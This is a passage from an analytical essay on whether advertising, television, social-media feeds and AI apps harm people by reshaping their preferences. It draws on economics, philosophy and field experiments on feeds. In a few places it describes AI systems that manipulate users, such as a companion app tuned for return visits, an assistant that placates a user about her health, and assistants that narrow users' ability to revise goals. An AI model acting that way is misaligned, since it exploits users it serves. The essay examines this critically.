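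If Owen, after another year of bicycle videos, stopped mending things and told his children that it was a waste of time, he would seem to have given up a value. Stigler and Becker would look for some other change. A lower price or new information could explain it, as either could have explained his buying the wheels. He might also have lost the knack of mending, or his new cycling friends might admire equipment more than thrift, so that mending no longer earned him respect. These are all worth checking, and one may well be the answer. But if none was, Stigler and Becker would keep looking for a hidden price. They acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly and say that we should judge it by how useful its explanations are. It can therefore guide economists' search for explanations, but it isn't evidence that Owen's values have survived.

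Even if his values have survived, he may still have been harmed. Marta's case shows this more clearly. If eight months with the app have left her out of practice at friendship and with fewer friends who still call, friendship is now harder for her, and she chooses less of it. This is a loss even if her tastes haven't changed. It is close to Hershock's fear that people's abilities waste away when machines do things for them. Stigler and Becker would add that someone who correctly foresees such difficulties and goes ahead is better off than if somebody had stopped her, but Marta didn't foresee them.

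### Advertisements as something people consume

Many advertisements, such as one showing a handsome man drinking cola on a beach, contain almost no information about the product. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, argued that even these don't change tastes. They treated the advertisement as a second product, which people consume along with the first. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article on Becker's book of that name, Murphy compares the two products to films and popcorn. Each makes people want the other, and nobody concludes that a film has changed the audience's taste in food. He and Becker also cite a finding by psychologists that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after they have bought it.

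This gives a test of whether an advertisement benefits the people who see it. It is a good if they would pay to see it and a bad if someone has to compensate them for seeing it. Magazine readers may well pay for the advertisements, but television viewers mostly have to be compensated, and on this theory the programmes are the compensation. Although Becker and Murphy criticise Galbraith, they think many broadcast advertisements sell more of the product by making viewers anxious, envious or guilty, which leaves them worse off, much as a divorce can make someone unhappier and lead them to drink more.

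*Becker and Murphy on advertising* (John Q, 2006), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, concluded that Becker and Murphy's model supports Galbraith in most respects. An advertisement that makes people dissatisfied with what they own raises demand for the product just as well as one that adds to its glamour. In the comments, Neel Krishnaswami objected that the two sides contradict each other, because Galbraith thought companies could change people's tastes and Becker and Murphy assume that nobody can. Krishnaswami is right about the theory of tastes, but Galbraith and his critics agree on the practical point that higher sales don't show that an advertisement did people any good.

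If Owen had come to want carbon wheels after watching glossy films of riders in the Alps, Becker and Murphy would say that his values had not changed and that the wheels are worth more to him when he also has the films. One could test this by taking the films away, after which the wheels should lose some of their appeal. If he still scorned mending after a year without the films, this explanation would look weaker, though its defenders could reply that he remembers them.

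The theory is harder to apply to Marta, because her app has no separate advertisement. She uses the app for its sympathy, which also makes her want more of it. She would gladly pay for that sympathy, so by Becker and Murphy's test it is a good. The test works well for influences that people dislike, but it can't detect a harmful one that they enjoy, because it relies on what they want now.

### Who may call a satisfied person's preferences false

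Hayek ended his essay with the political objection that Galbraith's argument would give officials an excuse to make people spend their incomes on purposes Galbraith approved of. The same objection applies to many criticisms of feeds and chatbots, because anyone who says that a satisfied person's preferences aren't really hers is claiming some authority over her. Suppose a counsellor tells Marta that the app has caused her contentment. If he treats her protests as further evidence of this, he is, like Marcuse, making a claim that nothing she says can count against.

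Designers who want AI to improve people's lives face the problem directly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the right to define flourishing. The candidates it considers include individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions. An app would be acting on somebody's answer to these questions whether it nagged Marta to go out on Thursdays or kept quiet.

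The objection is a strong argument against taking the app away from Marta, but it doesn't show that the counsellor is mistaken. Marta could have been harmed even if nobody else has the right to intervene. Similarly, a man may be correct that his brother's fiancée is only after the money and still have no right to stop the wedding.

A regulator can also act without overruling Marta. John Q proposed taxing billboards at rates similar to what television stations charge for advertising. Television viewers get programmes in return for their attention, he argued, while drivers get nothing for theirs. In principle the advertiser should pay everyone who drives past, but that is impractical, so the advertiser would pay a tax instead. Drivers would remain free to want and buy whatever they like. In the same way, a regulator could forbid the company behind Marta's app to select replies by how often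 users return, and leave her free to talk to the app all night.

People still lose something under such rules. One reader replied to the post that he liked billboards because looking for the letters of the alphabet on them kept him awake on a dull interstate. Marta might well find the reformed app less charming and resent the change. But the regulator claims much less authority than the counsellor, because it has limited what a company may do without judging her state of mind.

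Another way to answer the objection is to rely on Marta's own later judgment. If she learns how the company chose its replies and is angry, the complaint comes from her rather than from an official. Some people object in advance. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, making this the most disliked trait. They wanted to make their own decisions and worried about bias. The figure comes from sorting respondents' own comments, so it doesn't follow that the other 82 percent would welcome being influenced.

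Waiting for a later verdict has an advantage over the counsellor's method, because the verdict can go against the critic. If Marta hears about the tests, thinks it over for a month and doesn't mind, an honest critic has to count that in the company's favour. But other things influence her later verdict too, including whoever told her about the tests, and people who never find out won't complain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also describes an AI assistant that faithfully pursues a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing her ability to revise it. If that happened to Marta, her failure to object would prove nothing. Hershock fears this outcome. Protection would then have to come from limits on companies' methods, which don't depend on anyone noticing the loss.

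### Never a harm, or no proof of harm

None of these economists shows that shaping what people want is never harmful, which would be a much bigger claim. Becker and Murphy even think that many advertisements leave viewers worse off.

Their arguments do support the weaker claim that shaping someone's desires does not by itself prove harm. A critic who says the app has harmed Marta must show more than that it changed what she wants. She may have come to believe something false about her friends, lost the habit of keeping up with people, or become less able to think about whether she likes how she is living. The critic would need evidence for any of these. Her preference for the app and the company's part in it are not enough, because both would look the same if she had simply found something she enjoys more than choir gossip.

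The company has a similar burden of proof if it wants to claim that the app does Marta good. A five-star rating from her wouldn't meet it, because the rating doesn't measure whatever she used to get from her friends on Thursdays.

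## By whose standard a changed person is worse off

To show that a change has left someone worse off, critics need a standard for measuring the loss, and the change may have altered that standard too. Ruth, another invented case, spends her free evenings reading novels. She would rate an evening of reading 10 out of 10 and one of scrolling through short videos 4. Then she installs a video app whose makers keep the clips that hold people's attention longest. A year later, she rates reading 5 and scrolling 9, and she scrolls most evenings.

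| | Reading | Scrolling | Scrolling instead of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ratings before | 10 | 4 | Loses 6 |
| Ruth's ratings after | 5 | 9 | Gains 4 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no single course of action is best by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They add that the numbers alone may not be enough to decide it. Suppose a boy rates scrolling 10 and reading 4. A patient librarian spends a year finding him books, and his ratings change to 5 and 9. The arithmetic is the same as Ruth's, but most people would thank the librarian and blame the app. Perhaps they think reading is better for people or that librarians use better methods, or perhaps they just look down on videos.

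### The earlier self and the later self

If we judge by earlier preferences, the librarian harmed the boy, and so did nearly everyone who helped him grow up. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that serves only a patient's initial preferences, and so might encourage his existing unhealthy patterns of thought. It is also unclear how far back to go, since Ruth preferred cartoons to novels when she was nine.

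Judging by later preferences allows for growth, but it also rewards successful conditioning. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to keep her healthy and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant aiming for her eventual satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep urging her to eat well, and she would end up truly satisfied. The standard also gives an odd result in Ruth's case. Halfway through the year, she rated reading 7.5 and scrolling 6.5, so by her preferences at that point, an evening of scrolling left her 1 point worse off. Once the app had changed her preferences further, the same evening counted as a gain.

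Derek Parfit described a purer case in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to make you addicted to a drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection. The desire becomes painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections bring neither pleasure nor pain and do no other harm. Hardly anyone would want this. But if each satisfied desire made a life go better in proportion to its strength, you ought to accept, since thousands of satisfied mornings would outweigh your present wish not to be an addict.

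Parfit proposed to solve this by counting only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or a large part of it. You can prefer a life without the drug even if you would want every dose once addicted. This helps if Ruth still wants a life with books in it but ends up on her phone each night. But if the year also changed the life she wants, her global preferences before and after will conflict just as her ratings do.

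The drug also gives no pleasure, whereas Ruth may enjoy her evenings. Parfit's case shows that creating a desire and then satisfying it needn't benefit anyone, but it doesn't show that her enjoyment is worthless. Her 9 counts for something if it mostly measures amusement, but if it mostly measures relief at giving in to an urge to pick up the phone, she is close to Parfit's addict.

### A vote for every self

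The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argued that someone whose values change over time should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If the earlier Ruth has weight $w$ and the later Ruth has the rest, reading wins when

$$10w + 5(1-w) > 4w + 9(1-w), \quad\text{that is, when } w > 0.4$$

Reading scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, if the weights are equal, but lower if the earlier Ruth gets slightly less weight. The result therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set.

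One natural choice is to give each adult year the same weight. If Ruth read for fifteen years and then scrolls for forty-five, the earlier Ruth gets a weight of 0.25, and scrolling scores higher than reading, 7.75 to 6.25. Under this rule, an app could gain most of the weight by reaching people young. A self the app produced seems to deserve less weight than one Ruth developed by herself, but we can apply that principle only if we already know which changes are legitimate.

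Averaging also assumes that a 9 from the later Ruth means as much as a 9 from the earlier one. The app may only have made her more generous with her ratings. Pettigrew was writing about people deciding for themselves, but a company that applied his method to its users would have a stake in the result and would be choosing their weights for them.

### Reflection and objective goods

We could instead ask what Ruth would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends serving such informed preferences where possible. This works well when a change comes from a mistake. If Ruth reads less because she believes her friends have all given up novels, someone can tell her that they haven't. But the earlier and later Ruth could have the same information, think it over and still disagree, because they start from different tastes.

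The later Ruth may also find it harder to reflect. Kanwal and Tran describe a recommender whose short, stimulating clips gradually shorten people's attention spans and make them less willing to engage with anything long. Their formal test of whether people endorse a change uses the preferences people end up with, so thorough enough conditioning would pass it, as it would pass Frankfurt's. They acknowledge that the test involves value judgements that need more work.

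In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill suggested instead asking people who know both pleasures which they prefer. Ruth knows both and picks scrolling. Mill answered such cases by arguing that people can lose the capacity for higher pleasures through lack of use, and then they no longer count as good judges. That is surely true sometimes, but a defender of the app could say that the earlier Ruth had never learned to enjoy videos properly. This may sound absurd, but eighteenth-century critics likewise thought that novels were ruining young readers.

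On an objective account, such as Tasioulas's, some pursuits are good for people whether or not they want them, so neither set of ratings settles whether a changed person is worse off. This account easily explains the case of Parfit's addict, since the injections add nothing worthwhile to her life. It is harder to apply to Ruth, because "reading" and "scrolling" are broad categories. She may have been reading the same sort of thriller for ten years, and she may be learning Portuguese from the clips. Someone would have to look at what she reads and watches, and might still find that neither is better overall.

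Tasioulas's point that such goods are often incommensurable also applies here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that an AI system that treated one career as best might push someone into it before she had formed any preference. Ruth's ratings may hide the same problem, since perhaps she never valued a novel at 10 and an evening of jokes at 4, and simply liked them for different reasons.

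### Advertising judged by both tastes

Economists faced this problem when they tried to judge whether firms advertise too much. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman compared more advertising with less twice, once by consumers' old tastes and once by their new ones. If both comparisons give the same answer, nobody has to decide which tastes should count. They found that firms with market power tend to advertise too much by either standard.

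An example with made-up figures shows how this can happen. A firm sells 100 candles at \$10 each, and each costs \$6 to make. A campaign costing \$84 would let it sell 110 candles at \$10.40. Its profit before paying for the campaign would rise from \$400 to \$484, so the campaign would just pay for itself. The ten extra candles are worth an average of \$10.60 each by the buyers' new tastes and \$9.80 by their old ones.

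| | By the old tastes | By the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ten extra candles | \$98 | \$106 |
| Cost of making them | \$60 | \$60 |
| Cost of the campaign | \$84 | \$84 |
| Overall loss | \$46 | \$38 |

The firm breaks even because it also collects 40 cents more for each of the first hundred candles. That moves \$40 from the buyers to the firm without producing anything. The argument depends on advertising raising the price, so it fails where advertising lowers prices, perhaps by helping buyers learn about a cheap newcomer.

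Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected in a 1979 comment that this method leaves out the extra enjoyment that the new tastes bring. In the example, people become willing to pay 80 cents more for each candle. If that reflects 80 cents' worth of extra pleasure, the first hundred candles bring an additional \$80, and the loss of \$38 becomes a gain of \$42. The objection is fair, but willingness to pay more doesn't prove more pleasure, because an advertisement can also sell candles by making people miserable without them, as Becker and Murphy recognised.

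This suggests comparing the 10 that Ruth gave her old evenings at the time with the 9 she gives her evenings now. She has then lost 1, but only if the two ratings are comparable, which is the same assumption that averaging needed.

Dixit and Norman's method cannot determine whether Ruth is worse off on her usual evenings, because her old and new tastes disagree. But about once a week she runs out of clips she likes and keeps flicking until two in the morning. By her old tastes, such a night scores 1 and reading would have scored 10; by her new tastes, the scores are 3 and 5. She is worse off on those nights by both standards, and therefore by any weighted average of the two.

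### Values that ought to change

Requiring a person's old and new tastes to agree can seem too cautious, since some of the best changes in people's lives would fail that test. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and published an attack on the slave trade in 1788. His younger self would have been a poor judge of the change. It was an improvement because of what the trade did to the people in the ships' holds. His older self's approval didn't make it one, since a man who had changed in the opposite direction might have approved just as warmly.

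Moral progress is therefore a good reason not to treat either self as the final authority. But it concerns whether Newton became a better man, and he could have become better while remorse made his life harder. It is less relevant to Ruth, whose choice between novels and videos has no obvious victims.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main everyday example is having a child. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, when all your friends who have done it say they love it. You can't know beforehand what it would be like for you, and your friends may love it only because becoming vampires changed them.

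This weakens the claims of the earlier self, whose rating of an unknown life is close to a guess. But Ruth had watched many short videos before she installed the app, so her rating of 4 was reasonably well informed. The vampire example is also a reason to be wary of an app's five-star reviews, since the app may have changed what the reviewers value. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Ruth, however, only wanted something to do on the bus, and nobody had told her that she might stop enjoying novels.

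In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes people who set out to acquire a value. A student may take a class in classical music because he suspects he is missing something, although he can't yet hear what it is. Callard calls his reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value he only partly grasps. He expects to understand the music better later, and he treats his future self as the better judge of its value.

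That gives the later self some authority, because the earlier self was trying to become that person. Ruth never tried to become fonder of short videos. But people also come to love things they never sought. A man might take in his late brother's dog out of duty and find, a year later, that he can't imagine living without a dog. It would be absurd to say the change damaged him just because he hadn't sought it.

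### How the change came about

Because the ratings can't settle every case, several writers have instead proposed tests of how a person's values changed. Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One listens to it for weeks because he suspects it has some value, much like Callard's student. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third comes to love it by watching recommended videos.

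Ammann proposes asking how far each person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The jazz student passes this test and the cult member fails it, though they end up with the same taste. The viewer and Ruth fall somewhere in between. Ruth could have deleted the app on any day of the year, but she may have had less and less attention left to consider it. The test resembles the historical accounts of autonomy but puts more emphasis on being able to turn back. Being able to turn back can't be an absolute requirement, since parents can't change their minds halfway and parenthood is still legitimate.

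*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes to tell them apart by asking people about their second-order desires. One of its two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A feed that avoided changing anyone's preferences would not help him, so Ashton and Franklin criticise proposals that penalise shifts in preference without asking whether the user welcomes them.

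People also have preferences about how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from study but not one that comes from a company's experiments. Ashton and Franklin therefore want a recommender to predict how an item will affect someone and ask her first, a little like the age ratings and warnings on films. Ruth's app might have displayed the message, "People like you enjoy reading about half as much after a year. Continue?" She probably would not have agreed. But the company may not be able to make such a prediction. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could first change what people want their preferences to be, and then get their consent honestly.

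Kanwal and Tran combine their test of endorsement with four other limits on a system's influence:

- It shouldn't set a person's passing wants against her deeper commitments.
- It shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

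The limit on distance doesn't distinguish the app from the librarian, since each moved two ratings by 5 points. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by varying the comparison with the setting, so an educational system might have to meet the standard of a human tutor. But somebody still has to decide that the librarian is a tutor and the app isn't, and Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs such commitments. The limit on false beliefs is easier to apply because it concerns facts. The last limit is useful in practice, since a company that doesn't know whether Ruth would welcome the change could at least avoid making it harder for her to return to her books.

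*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests judging an assistant by the standards of its role rather than by its user's preferences, much as we expect a librarian to help people find books without trying to keep them in the building. It also points out that an assistant scored on how well it satisfies each request has reason to steer people toward requests that are easy to satisfy. A possible remedy, though nobody yet knows how to build it at scale, is a system that works hard at whatever its user asks but has no preference about what she asks for. Such an assistant would find Ruth a good novel on Monday and good videos on Tuesday, and would gain nothing by steering her from novels to videos.

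Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider assistants that keep up with their users' changing values. In their model, circumstances drift at speed $v$ and people adapt to them at rate $k$. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values, which it updates at rate $\lambda$, and pulls her towards that average with strength $\alpha$. For one user under steady drift, her values end up behind her circumstances by

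$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda k}\,v$$

With the paper's standard settings, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 0.05$, she lags by $40v$, twice as far as she would if the assistant had no pull on her. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 cuts the lag to $24v$. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that update quickly and reduce their pull when circumstances change.

This is a reasonable way to avoid holding people to old values, but it can't show which new values are worth having. The model assumes that people do better when their values fit their surroundings, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that it doesn't distinguish useful drift from harmful drift. If everyone Ruth knew took to scrolling, the model would treat her new taste as successful adaptation, and an assistant that kept reminding her of her novels as an obstacle to that adaptation.

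### What Ruth has lost

These are the results for a usual evening and for one of the late nights, each compared with an evening of reading:

| Standard | Usual evening of scrolling | Flicking until two |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Loses 6 | Loses 9 |
| Later preferences | Gains 4 | Loses 2 |
| Equal mix of the two | Loses 1 | Loses 5.5 |
| Her old rating of the old evening against her new rating of the new one | Loses 1 | Loses 7 |
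| Preferences on reflection | Depends on which Ruth reflects | Almost certainly a loss |
| Objective goods | Depends on the books and the clips | A loss, at least of sleep |

The late nights are bad for Ruth by every standard, so a critic can call them harmful without claiming to know her true self or judging the merits of novels. A company could stop the feed at midnight for the same reason. Her usual evenings are a loss by some standards and a gain by others, so a critic who calls them harmful has to defend a particular standard.

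The tests of process are relevant to whether the company wronged Ruth, which doesn't depend on these ratings. Nobody asked her whether she wanted her tastes to change, and she has a complaint if she would have refused.

Whether the year as a whole was bad for Ruth by both sets of preferences depends on how often the late nights happen. With one a week, the later Ruth gains 4 on each of the other six evenings and loses 2 on the late one, so she is 22 ahead for the week. With five a week, she gains 8 and loses 10, so she would have done better to keep reading, even by the tastes the app gave her.

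## What advertising, television and feeds have done to values

Owen, Marta and Ruth are fictional, and their values changed because the examples required it. Real people's values may be harder to change. Researchers have spent decades studying how commercial media affect people, but mostly by recording purchases, votes, births and opinions, which are easier to measure than values. Only a few studies come close to measuring values themselves.

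### Advertising

Companies advertise mainly to sell things, and television advertising seems to have a rather weak effect even on sales. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated this effect for 288 brands. Sales and advertising can rise together without one causing the other. For example, ice-cream makers advertise in summer, when people would buy more ice cream anyway. Shapiro and colleagues adjusted for such factors, partly by comparing adjacent areas in different television markets, where similar shoppers had seen different amounts of advertising.

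Advertising elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. The study's estimates were much smaller than earlier research had suggested, and a sizable share were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. More than 80 percent of the brands lost money on the last dollar they spent on advertising, and only a third made money on their advertising overall.

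This makes it hard to believe that companies can make people want whatever they have to sell. If a national campaign can barely persuade shoppers to switch soap, it is unlikely to change their values. But a comparison between brands can't detect an effect that all advertisements have together. Suppose forty years of commercials had taught everyone to treat shopping as a cure for boredom. People on both sides of the market border would have learned this, so the comparison would show no difference. Television commercials also differ from feeds in that they don't adapt to each viewer.

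In *Advertising as a major source of human dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) looked for an effect of advertising as a whole. They combined data on national advertising spending with surveys of about a million Europeans in 27 countries between 1980 and 2011. The surveys asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, on a four-point scale. When a country's advertising spending rose, life satisfaction there tended to fall afterwards. Michel and colleagues call this negative correlation large. They suggest that advertising can help people by informing them, but can also make them want things they cannot have.

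The finding is less secure than a sample of a million respondents suggests, because advertising spending varied only by country and year, and 27 countries over 32 years give at most 864 combinations. Michel and colleagues adjusted for people's personal circumstances, lasting differences between countries, events that affected every country in a given year, and the business cycle. They couldn't adjust for everything else that might change in one country in a given year. For example, a government that opened television to advertisers might also have made it easier to borrow, and debt could have caused the unhappiness.

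Even if advertising did make people less satisfied, their values may not have changed. A woman who has always judged her kitchen against other people's will be less satisfied after seeing fifty better ones on television, but her standard is the same. Lower satisfaction would be evidence of harm rather than of new values, so Becker and Murphy, who deny that advertising changes tastes, could accept it.

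### Television

Better evidence that commercial media can change values comes from television programmes. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed the same people in rural India for three years, during which cable television reached some of their villages. Among other things, they counted the situations in which people thought it acceptable for a man to beat his wife. This comes close to measuring a value in the strict sense, because it records a standard applied across several situations.

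After cable television arrived in rural India, people found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and women had more autonomy. Jensen and Oster report that some of these effects were as large as those associated with about five years of education, and that rural attitudes moved much closer to urban ones.

More girls also enrolled in school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between them. Television may have taught people which answers sound respectable to an interviewer, but that is a weaker explanation for these changes than for their stated attitudes. Cable companies may also have chosen villages that were already modernising. Jensen and Oster argue that existing trends don't explain the results, although a new road that arrived in the same year as cable might still have contributed.

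The evidence from Brazil is about behaviour. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examines the spread of Globo, the network that made nearly all the country's soap operas. Families in these programmes were much smaller than real Brazilian families. Globo's signal reached different areas at different times, so the study could use census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women who had it with women who didn't.

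Women in the areas that Globo reached had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women who already had children were deciding to stop. La Ferrara and colleagues think the stories themselves helped lower fertility, though television might have done so merely by giving couples something else to do in the evening. One of their reasons is that the programmes also influenced what parents named their children.

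It is less clear whether these women came to value something new. Some may have always wanted fewer children and taken courage from seeing small families on screen. Others may have begun to admire a different kind of life. Both groups would have had fewer children, so researchers can't tell them apart using census data.

The Italian evidence is the closest to Hershock's worry. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studied Mediaset, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, which spread across Italy in stages during the early 1980s and showed only light entertainment before 1985. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, people who had received his channels early were more likely to vote for his party, and the difference persisted for five elections. Heavy viewers accounted for most of it, especially those who were very young or old when the network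 arrived.

People change parties for many reasons, so a change in votes doesn't necessarily show a change in values. But Durante and colleagues also found that people who had watched entertainment television as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. They think this left these viewers more open to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. If so, a business selling light entertainment weakened some of the abilities people need to judge political aims, long before its owner had a party. This resembles the loss of skill that Hershock fears, although Italians did still vote Berlusconi out. Some of the lasting difference could also come from later viewing, since people who got used to his channels in 1983 may still have been watching them in the 1990s.

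Most people would regard the change in India as good. People disagree more about whether Brazilian families should have become smaller. The Indian change may have been a loss by the initial preferences of a man who thought he was entitled to hit his wife, but as with John Newton and the slave trade, his earlier preferences aren't the ones that matter most. Cable may even have given the Indian villagers some power to revise their values by showing them other ways to live. Hershock wants people to live among working alternatives for much the same reason.

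The effects of broadcast television are easier to find than those of a personalised feed. Everyone in a village saw roughly the same programmes, so if their values changed at all, they probably changed in the same direction. A feed might make one person more religious and her neighbour less so, and an average taken over both would show no change.

### Switching an algorithm off and on

Most experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the changes: showing posts in chronological order, limiting reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources, and removing political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes measured. Most of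 these results appeared in 2023, and many people took them as good news about algorithms.

Later researchers pointed out that most of these users had already been exposed to the algorithm for years. Switching it off would reveal its influence only if that influence faded quickly, so a lack of change would not show that the algorithm had never affected them.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching between the algorithmic and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users of X, formerly Twitter, and asked which feed each one already used. About three quarters used the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.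 The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed with algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
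| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off did almost nothing. After seven weeks, the people who had switched it on looked much like those who had been using it all along. This is what we would expect if the algorithm had already influenced its regular users before the experiment began. (The comparison is only suggestive, because people had originally chosen their own feeds.)

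The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched it off generally kept following the same kinds of accounts as before, so the algorithm could still influence their feeds. This helps explain why Meta's users didn't change.

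The effects were modest. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched the algorithm on were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed with the chronological feed. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be more conservative than one from the second about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithm had no effect. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. The result applies to one platform in one summer, and people who choose a chronological feed may react to an algorithm differently from people who don't.

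None of this shows that people's values changed. Their party identification stayed the same, and so did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that these identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That is plausible, but the experiment gives no evidence that they would eventually shift.

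YouTube-style recommendations had even less effect. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a purpose-built copy of YouTube's interface. Showing people more partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on how polarised people's attitudes were. The experiments couldn't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users.

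### Changing what a feed promotes

In two other experiments, researchers reranked people's real feeds with a browser extension, without needing the platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), a language model scored political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

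The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. At the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group did, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties.

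Most of the 1,256 participants seem not to have realised what was happening, since 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants felt less angry and sad while reading a calmer feed, and angrier and sadder while reading a more hostile one. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer version with 9,386 people on Facebook and Reddit as well as X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added reliable news. Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, a person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a person with the usual feed in about 51 cases out of 100. The gap between people's warmth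 towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, but the researchers found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. These mixed results are as relevant to Hershock as the headline figure, because trust and empathy are closer to values than opinions about a prosecution are.

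If small effects steadily accumulated, we might expect the six-month experiment to change people more than the week-long one did. Its effect was no larger, but this is weak evidence against accumulation because the two experiments altered feeds in different ways. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

Both experiments are more directly relevant to Russell's claim that feeds can gain by changing their users. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent or in how often people liked or shared posts, whether the feed was more or less hostile. With the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. These results give little sign that platforms would lose much by making people less hostile.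 X's own algorithm increased engagement in the 2023 experiment, but it also chose much more popular posts, with nearly five times as many likes on average. People may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining, whether or not their opinions had changed. So these experiments show that feeds can shift attitudes, but not that those shifts increase engagement.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

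Hershock is concerned with a whole society over a generation, while these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people for at most six months. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough because, in the industry's experience, people adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But that experience mostly concerns how people use a product, and their values might take years to change.

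The participants' ages are another limitation. Everyone in the reranking experiments was an adult, and the participants in Gauthier's were about fifty on average. In Italy, some of the largest effects appeared in people who had been children when commercial television arrived. Hershock worries especially about children, and we can learn little about them from experiments on middle-aged users of X.

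Even a very long experiment on individuals would miss some of what a feed does to a society. Let $v_i$ be how far person $i$'s values have moved. Let $x_i$ be 1 if her own feed uses the algorithm and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{x}$ be the share of the population whose feeds use it. As a simple model, suppose

$$v_i = b\,x_i + c\,\bar{x}$$

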